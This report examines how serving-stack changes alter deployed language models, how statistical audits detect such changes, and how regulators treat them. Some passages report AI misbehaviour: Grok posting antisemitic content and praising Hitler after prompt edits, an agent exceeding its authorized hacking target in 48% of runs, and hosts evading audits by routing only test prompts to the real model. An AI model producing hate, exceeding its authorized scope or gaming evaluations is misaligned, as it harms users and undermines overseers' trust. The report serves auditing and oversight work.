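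When one program starts another, it normally passes on values called environment variables. Some of these list the folders where the new program can find shared code, such as fast mathematics libraries. Codex deleted these variables as it started. A program that Codex then ran on the user's computer might fail to find the fast library and use a slower one without an error message. The same program ran at full speed when the user started it by hand.

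In Fitch's test, a mathematical task took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should have run on a graphics chip, but gives no timings for them. OpenAI confirms slowdowns of more than 10 times in its release notes and credits Fitch's investigation. According to the note attached to OpenAI's fix, the precaution had simply seemed prudent and was not a response to any known security problem.

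This fault affected only users with certain software setups. It could change what an agent did, although it did not directly change the model's text. At one eleventh of the normal speed, a 20-second test would take 3 minutes and 40 seconds. If the client stopped the test after two minutes, the model would receive a timeout report instead of the result, and might try again or rewrite correct code. The October investigation found the model retrying tasks with longer time limits while this fault was present, but nobody has shown that the two were connected.

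### Grok's instructions on X

Edits to the text supplied to a model can also change its output on political topics and whether it produces hate speech. In 2025 this happened several times to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies publicly when users of the social network X mention it.

In February, users found that Grok had been following an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help. The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

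On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball, animals and taxes. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a case in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Because the system prompt accompanies every message, the instruction was present even when the question was about baseball.

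xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its prompt review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised further checks and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could examine each change.

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. xAI disabled the bot that evening. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and active for 16 hours. The update had accidentally added old instructions to the text Grok received.

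xAI removed instructions one at a time to find the harmful ones, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt. It identified three:

- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human, keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

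The client gives the model the earlier posts in a thread along with the user's question. If those posts are hateful, a model that follows the instruction about tone will write something hateful too. According to xAI, the instruction led Grok to put consistency with the thread ahead of responding responsibly or refusing "unsavory requests". The instruction therefore changed Grok's refusals as well as its opinions, although xAI published no refusal rates from before or after the update.

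Czopek notes that over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The offensive posts followed both this edit and the code update, but xAI blamed only the update, and outsiders cannot repeat its tests. If separate code can insert further instructions, readers of the published prompt also can't be sure they are seeing everything the model receives.

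Musk suggested that the weights were partly responsible. In a July 12 post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The weights determine how a model responds to a prompt, so another model might have refused to produce such answers under the same instructions. The sudden start on July 8 is good evidence that changed instructions triggered the behavior. The later improvement is weaker evidence of the cause, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, while it was still making repairs.

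## How a changed serving stack is detected

Users often notice a change in a served model before its provider can explain it. People complained about Claude in August 2025 and about Claude Code in March 2026. Both times Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even though it tested its models regularly. Random variation in test scores can easily hide a small fault. Tests that compare answers to the same prompts, or check for one symptom, need far fewer questions, and outsiders can run some of them.

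### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

In 2025, Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks did not show the decline that users reported. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and benchmarks usually score only the final answer. If the server inserts a wrong word halfway through a solution and Claude corrects it in the next sentence, the score stays the same, although a user would see the mistake.

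Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Because the three faults overlapped, users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes to its systems.

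In its April 2026 report, Anthropic explains why a Claude Code bug that erased earlier reasoning was hard to detect. Some employees were using a test version instead of the one customers had, and an internal message-queuing experiment made the bug hard to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when employees tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. An hour-long break triggered the bug, and a quick test would not create one.

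Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a provider wants to know whether an update has lowered a model's accuracy from p_1 to p_2. If it gives each version its own random set of questions, the number of questions needed per version is approximately

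n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × [p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)] / (p_1 - p_2)^2

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, which is called its power. For a drop from 80% to 77%, the part in square brackets is 0.337 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 2,900.

The number of questions needed grows quickly as the drop in accuracy shrinks. In early August 2025, Anthropic's routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a fault ruins 0.8% of answers at random, accuracy falls from 80% to 79.36%, and the provider needs about 62,000 questions per version to detect the drop.

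| Share of answers ruined | Accuracy after the fault | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.36% | 62,000 |
| 1.6% | 78.72% | 15,700 |
| 3.75% | 77% | 2,900 |
| 16% | 67.2% | 180 |

The routing error affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, but 180 questions might not have revealed it, because many misrouted requests probably still got a correct answer. If the error caused wrong answers to one in ten misrouted requests, the provider would have needed the 15,700 questions in the second row.

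Many benchmarks are much smaller than this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a set of 164 questions, on which a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A 3-point drop would be well within normal variation.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. With sticky routing, a test that sends all its questions in one conversation may reach only one server, so it could miss the fault or find it in every answer. Ten rewordings of the same question aren't independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all versions of a question as one unit when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make random variation look like a real change.

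### Asking both versions the same questions

A provider can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for comparing any two models. Questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in the two scores is shared and cancels out in the comparison.

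*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to changes in serving software. It uses a form of McNemar's test, a 1947 method that considers only the questions that one version answers correctly and the other incorrectly. If the update has no effect on accuracy, each of these questions is equally likely to have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

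Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 780 afterward, with 60 answers changing from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If the update had no effect on accuracy, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of at least 60 of the 100 changes being from right to wrong would be 2.8%. The drop is therefore probably real. A tester who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would put the chance of such a drop at about 14% and might dismiss it as noise.

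If f is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, the number of questions needed becomes approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 × f / (p_1 - p_2)^2

Kübler and colleagues say that f is typically around 10% when a developer optimizes a model's serving software. At that rate, detecting the 3-point drop takes about 870 questions instead of 2,900, and detecting the drop from 80% to 79.36% takes about 19,000 instead of 62,000. Much of f can come from rounding differences and random sampling, which a serving engine's deterministic mode and fixed seeds can remove. If the fault were the only thing changing results, f would be 0.64%, and about 1,200 questions would be enough to detect the smaller drop.

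The method also detected a real change, in which Kübler and colleagues rounded the KV cache and attention calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This lowered the model's accuracy over several benchmarks by 0.79%. Under the paired test, the chance of such a result without a real decline was less than 1 in 50,000. They report that the test can detect drops as small as 0.3%. They suggest leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, since these add computation but no evidence. This let them cut the large MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful questions.

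When a model samples its answers at random, it also helps to collect several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers can let a tester detect differences several times smaller.

Testers can also use pairing to test refusals, as Kadadekar did for batching. They can check the method with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged system. If the null test shows a difference much more often than the intended 5% of the time, they have underestimated the noise.

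### Looking for one symptom

Testing for a specific symptom can take even fewer questions. Suppose a fault puts Thai characters into 0.8% of answers to English questions, and a healthy server never does this. About 200 answers then give an 80% chance of seeing the symptom at least once. Detecting the same fault by its effect on accuracy could take 62,000 questions per version.

The check for unexpected characters that Anthropic added after the 2025 faults is a test of this kind. It takes little compute, but it wouldn't detect a fault that replaced one English word with another. Accuracy tests are much less sensitive but can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, so a provider needs both.

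### Comparing a host with a reference copy

Someone who rents a model from a host can't inspect the host's servers, but if the weights are public, they can run their own copy and compare its outputs with the host's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a statistical test for this. The test checks only whether the two sets of text could have come from the same distribution, so it doesn't require known correct answers to the prompts.

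The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to the reference copy, several times each, with the same sampling settings. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the software counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

average match between two reference answers + average match between two host answers - 2 × average match between a reference answer and a host answer

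If these averages are 12, 14 and 10 out of 50 positions, the result is 12 + 14 - (2 × 10) = 6. If both systems produced the same distribution of text, the three averages would be nearly equal and the result would be close to zero. To test whether 6 could be due to chance, the software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation many times. If few random splits give a result as large as 6, the two systems probably differ.

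In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected an average of ten continuations of each. With false alarms limited to 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of change, including 4-bit and 8-bit quantization and watermarking. It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit model from a 32-bit one. It could also detect a small amount of further training, even when the model was trained on code and tested on Wikipedia text.

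They then tested 31 services that nine companies offered in summer 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 did. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, chance alone would explain fewer than one. Perplexity's services failed every test, and sample outputs suggested that their text was less varied than the reference. Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company didn't see the results before publication.

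Each test in the audit cost at most a dollar, so individual customers could afford to repeat it. A failed test doesn't show that a host's answers are worse, because differences in text were only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on programming problems. The test also missed many changes, even in the simulations, so a pass doesn't prove that the model is unchanged.

A dishonest host could also try to recognize test prompts and send only those to the full model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The tester takes one answer per prompt from the host and ranks it among many answers from a local copy of the full model. If the host runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks indicate a difference.

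### Watching one service over time

Outsiders have no reference copy of closed models such as Claude or GPT, but they can compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones if regular testing is cheap enough.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to detect changes in services that return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record these log probabilities. Rounding makes the values vary between requests, so they average several requests from each period and test whether the averages differ by more than random variation would explain.

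The comparison of methods used 290 slightly altered copies of five open models, made by training them a little more, deleting some weights or adding noise. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
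| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing did worse here than in the simulations by Gao and colleagues, partly because many of the changes were tiny. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of further training.

The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 9 likely changes among 14 services from Fireworks and 7 among 36 from Nebius. The method can't show whether a provider changed the weights, the number format, the system prompt or the chips, or whether the answers got worse. It could also miss faults that occur after the model has computed its probabilities, such as the sampling bug that dropped Claude's most likely token. A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests would rarely appear in a small sample.

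Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that detects changes from the output text alone. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are about equally likely, so even a small change to the model noticeably shifts how often each one appears. The method costs one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

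Providers can also label their server configurations. OpenAI's API, for example, has offered a system_fingerprint code that identifies the configuration behind an answer. If both the code and the results change between two test runs, a developer has a reason to suspect the servers. The code doesn't reveal what changed, and an unchanged code rules out a relevant server change only if the provider updates it for every such change. It also wouldn't show a fault in client software.

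Repeating a public benchmark on different dates is an older approach. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used it and is often cited as evidence that a service can change without notice. Critics objected that the study had mistaken changes in formatting for lost ability. If a model that used to return bare program code starts putting formatting marks around the same code, a script that runs the whole reply will fail, and the score will fall even though the program is correct. Such a change is still worth detecting because it can break a customer's application, but the tester should score format and content separately.

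Many public benchmark trackers also use greedy decoding and short answers, as Gao and colleagues point out, so they could miss a fault that affects only sampled or longer answers.

### Checking individual tokens

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a token-by-token check that anyone with the model's weights can run. The checker runs the finished answer through their own copy of the model in one pass and compares each token with the one that copy would have chosen. Each choice is based on the provider's preceding text, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

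A checker can detect a changed serving stack even when outputs are sampled randomly, because it can generate the same random numbers if it knows the seed. Engines such as vLLM add a random number to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as softmax. At temperatures other than 1, the engine multiplies the random numbers by the temperature first.

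| Token | Checker's logit | Random number from the seed | Total at a temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| "Sorry" | 1.00 | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| "Well" | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The checker would choose "Sure". If the provider returned "Sorry", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it returned "Well", the gap is 1.70, which rounding would very rarely cause.

Karvonen and colleagues decided how much difference to accept by measuring the gaps between setups they considered correct, such as the same model on two types of Nvidia chip. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that rounding could change the choice of only about 2% of tokens. These should mostly be tokens where the model was uncertain, which is where Fu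 and colleagues saw the largest shifts from rounding.

A single suspicious token is weak evidence of a change. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the worst possible score, so a correctly sampled 1,000-token answer would contain about one such token. The checker therefore has to average over many tokens, and detecting smaller changes requires more of them. Karvonen and colleagues report these AUC values for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

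| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.769 |

The small temperature change remained hard to detect because the checker accepted several kinds of hardware as correct, and the differences between them hid the change. When the checker and the provider used the same chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

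The checker partly decides which differences count as honest noise. For the same Qwen model, a standard Hugging Face implementation differed from the vLLM reference by an average of 0.06 per token, slightly more than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights, even though nobody had deliberately changed it. Karvonen and colleagues left this implementation out of their accepted range because including it would have masked changes they wanted to find. A user might reasonably decide that such a large difference matters whatever its cause.

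Averages can also miss rare errors. The researchers simulated a bug in which, for 1% of tokens, the sampler picked randomly between the two most likely options, regardless of their probabilities. On the Qwen model, the average gap didn't reveal this bug, but a score that counted only the very largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The researchers recommend running several such scores at once, since each is sensitive to different faults.

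At temperature zero, the checker doesn't need a seed, so customers can already test hosts of open models. A November 2025 check covered about 500,000 tokens from each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

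Several kinds of change would still escape a token check:

- Outsiders can't check closed models, because they don't have the weights.
- A dishonest host could run the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.
- If the checker and the provider use the same faulty code, both may make the same mistake and agree.
- If client software removes part of a conversation before the server records it, the checker receives the same incomplete text. The tokens would match even though the user got a worse answer, as could have happened with Claude Code's reasoning bug.

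Karvonen and colleagues also haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, which would require the provider to record how it accepted or replaced each token.

### What Anthropic changed afterward

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, but it gave no figures for how small a fault they can detect. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate server can't detect a router that sends customers' requests to the wrong place. The company promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

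Mike Hearn, the commenter quoted by InfoQ, also objected that the plan relied too heavily on evaluations. His objection is strongest for faults like the compiler bug, where a direct test of the sampling code gives a definite result in seconds, while an accuracy test might need thousands of questions.

The Claude Code problems of 2026 revealed a different gap. Tests on the production servers would not have found them, because the servers were working correctly and the client was sending the wrong text or settings. In April, Anthropic announced further changes:

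- More employees will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as customers.
- Every edit to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, and engineers will continue to measure the effect of each line.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable will have a trial period, more tests and a gradual rollout.

A gradual rollout limits the number of people affected by a fault and provides a comparison group. If 5% of users get a new version while the rest keep the old one, both groups use the service on the same days, so a busy week or a wave of online complaints affects both. Suppose users report 1% of answers as bad under the old version and 1.2% under the new one. By the earlier formula, the provider needs about 43,000 answers per group to detect the difference. That would be a very large benchmark, but a service with millions of users can collect that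 many answers quickly. The provider must assign users to the groups at random, because people who volunteer for early versions may use the product differently.

User reports are still needed to detect faults that affect unusual situations, such as returning to a session after a long break. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the 2026 problems. A reproducible example is especially useful because an engineer can run the same request on the old and new versions and compare the results.

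## Whether an assessment covers the weights or the whole serving stack

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and unsafe behavior and decides whether the results are good enough. Months later, it may be running the same weights with a different number format, default effort level or system prompt. The old results still formally apply if the assessment covered only the weights, but some may be out of date if it covered the service that people use. Neither the law nor developers' own documents are consistent about which of the two an assessment covers.

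### What the law counts as a change

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many applications. An AI system is the working product that receives input and produces text, recommendations or decisions. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. By these definitions, Claude is a model and the Claude app is a system. It is less clear whether the kernels, router and sampler belong to the model or the system.

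Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to a system, made after it went on the market, that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. A high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, needs a new assessment after such a change.

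This definition depends on a change's effect, so a serving change can qualify. If a provider moves its applicant-ranking software to a 4-bit copy of the same model and accuracy falls too low to meet the Act's requirements, the provider has made a substantial modification without training anything. If accuracy stays high enough, it probably hasn't made one. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so it has no such assessment to renew.

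The European Commission instead measures changes to models by the computing power they use. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Rounding finished weights, lowering an effort default or adding a line to a prompt involves no training, so each counts as zero. A short round of training that removed a model's refusals would also fall far below the threshold. The Commission uses the threshold to decide which company has legal duties, so a change that falls below it can still be harmful.

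Developers of the most capable models can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published the same month. Signatories agree to update their safety report when a model's abilities or conditions of use change materially. The code's examples include new tools and more computing power when the model answers, so raising the default reasoning effort could require an update. Lowering the default fits these examples less well, even though lower effort weakened gpt-oss's refusals of some hidden harmful requests.

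The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them starting a year later. Most high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new such model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no test for what is substantial, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. One company could therefore treat a new number format as a substantial modification while another does not.

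SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A change that made a chatbot reproduce more copyrighted text would not pose that kind of risk. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't itself repeal a state law.

### What developers disclose about their tests

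Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, published when a model comes out. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic identifies the model it tested by its snapshot, a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot, the one available to the public.

The tests for dangerous abilities are an exception. Anthropic also tested earlier snapshots, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests, and used the highest score any of them reached. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model could do, but a customer can't use that score to judge how often the released model will help with something harmful.

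Even an estimate of the most a model can do depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it work through a long task. When Anthropic replaced its standard scaffold with an experimental one, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score on one test of AI research skills. None of the 16 employees surveyed believed that existing or near-future scaffolds would let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it could come close with a sufficiently powerful one. Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below the company's danger threshold therefore depended partly on a forecast about software that didn't yet exist.

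Effort levels can matter almost as much. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that most coding scores were averages over five trials at maximum effort and default sampling settings. On one hard coding test, the model family scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at max effort. It corrected this to high two days after publishing the card, so anyone who tried to reproduce the result from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

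The cards also show how safeguards outside the weights affect what people receive. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards, and infers from the shared model that Fable 5's alignment is similar to that of Mythos 5. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that the weights produce, but The Decoder reports that Fable 5 also has classifiers that flag risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and about copying the model's abilities. The Claude app sends flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which has different weights, and notifies the user. The API blocks them by default. More than 95% of sessions aren't affected, but the rest include the requests that matter most to a safety assessor.

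A system prompt can also affect how safely a model responds. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved its behavior, both on single requests and in longer conversations. A business that calls the model through the API with its own prompt can't assume the same improvement.

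OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, separates protections trained into the model from protections in the product. The product runs the agent in a sandbox that by default blocks network access and edits outside the user's project. OpenAI also cautions that its chat-based safety tests don't reflect the real-world risk of a coding model.

For its hacking exercises, OpenAI gave the model a Linux computer with common security tools and ran each exercise 16 times. It reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt has a pass@12 of 1 - 0.9^12, or 72%, so readers need the number of attempts to interpret the score. OpenAI attributes part of the model's record result to compaction, the client feature that summarizes a long history.

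Two results are hard to compare when it is unclear whether both models were tested with the same safeguards. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether an agent stays within its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI states that condition only for the older model. The whole improvement came from the model if Astra also ran without safeguards, but some of it may have come from the serving stack if Astra ran with them.

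### The same model with two scores

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark can depend heavily on the setup, meaning the software around the model. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and agents are scored by how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

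ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups for an earlier model, at every effort level. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it grows long.

| GPT-6 Astra's effort level | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
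| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made a difference of 45 points in the standard setup but only about 3 in the adapted one. The adapted setup added 36 points at max effort and 80 at low effort. Measuring the effect of effort in one setup would give the wrong answer for the other, so developers can't always test settings separately and add up their effects.

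OpenAI had found the cause of such gaps while investigating an older model's low scores. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about one-sixth. The Claude Code bug earlier in the year had discarded a model's reasoning in much the same way.

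OpenAI concluded that evaluations should use the settings in its products, because that is how people use its models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI's approach suits a customer choosing a product, who needs to know how well it works with its normal software, while ARC Prize's suits a researcher comparing models from several companies, who needs to hold the software constant.

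The standard setup can also still measure progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, its best score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, while the best score on the adapted setup rose only from 99.9% to 100%.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard setup and the adapted setup, and has promised to label them. Without labels, readers can easily misjudge how fast models are improving. Its results list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which matches the score from the standard setup, and 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the score from the adapted setup. The apparent gain is 92 points, but the gain on the standard setup alone was 55 points. These are all tests of ability, so they don't show that refusals depend on the setup to the same extent.

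### How medical regulators handle software changes

US medical-device rules provide an established way to decide when a change needs a new review. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use.

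An FDA guidance document from 2017 turns this rule into a series of questions about software:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer doesn't need a new clearance.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If so, again no new clearance is necessary.
3. Does it create or alter a risk, or a protection against a risk, that could involve significant harm? If so, the manufacturer generally needs a new clearance.
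4. Could it significantly affect how the device performs its medical function? If so, the same applies.

When the manufacturer decides against a new submission, it records its reasons. It compares each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, so that a series of small changes doesn't escape review. The guidance also lists compiler and software library changes among those a manufacturer should consider, even if the device's purpose and main algorithm stay the same.

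The second question matters for repairs too, because a repair may itself need review. After the top-k bug, Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which could slightly change Claude's output. Restoring its December 2024 workaround would have returned Claude's sampler to an earlier state. The switch brought the software closer to its specification if that was "sample correctly at the chosen top-p", but was a further change if the specification was "behave like the version we assessed". An assessor would need a written specification to know which applied.

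Manufacturers can also get approval for a range of changes in advance. Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI software two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that finds tumors in scans might let the manufacturer retrain it for new scanners and release the new version without another submission, provided it still finds at least 90% of tumors in a specified test.

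The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification.

Tumor-detection software is only partly comparable to a language model. It has a narrow purpose and a measurable right answer, so its maker can state a pass mark that covers most of what matters. People use chatbots for thousands of purposes and disagree about some of the requests they should refuse. US regulators also don't clear chatbots before release, so there is no officially approved version to compare with or return to.

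Another difference is that a device manufacturer decides what software goes into its device, while the developer of an open model can't stop independent hosts from quantizing it. A medical software update also has a version number and a release date, whereas a server can re-form a batch after every token. An advance plan could cover a range of batch sizes, but nobody could submit each batch for review.

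### The case for assessing weights

Weights are a fixed object that an assessor can identify by a hash, a short code computed from the file. If even one bit of the file changes, so does the hash. Two laboratories that get the same hash know they have tested the same model, and a regulator can use the hash years later to check whether a company is still using that model. A company can also protect the file from theft and tampering, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they do this for unreleased weights.

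Some safety tests involve weeks of work by outside experts or trials with human participants, and a developer can't repeat them for every software update. This is a reason to run them on the weights, which stay fixed across those updates. Anthropic reasons this way when it draws conclusions about Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because a tendency learned in training should mostly remain when the software around the model changes.

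For open releases, the weights may be all that a developer can assess, because anyone who downloads them can write a new system prompt, remove the classifiers and choose any temperature. It is then most useful for the developer to test what a capable and malicious person could make the model do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated the worst case by training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. A test of OpenAI's own servers would have shown little about that danger.

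Nobody can run weights alone. Every test also needs a number format, a prompt and a decoding rule, so an assessment of weights always covers some reference stack too. If the developer doesn't publish that stack, another tester may get a very different score from an identical weights file, as the two ARC-AGI-3 results show.

### The case for assessing the stack

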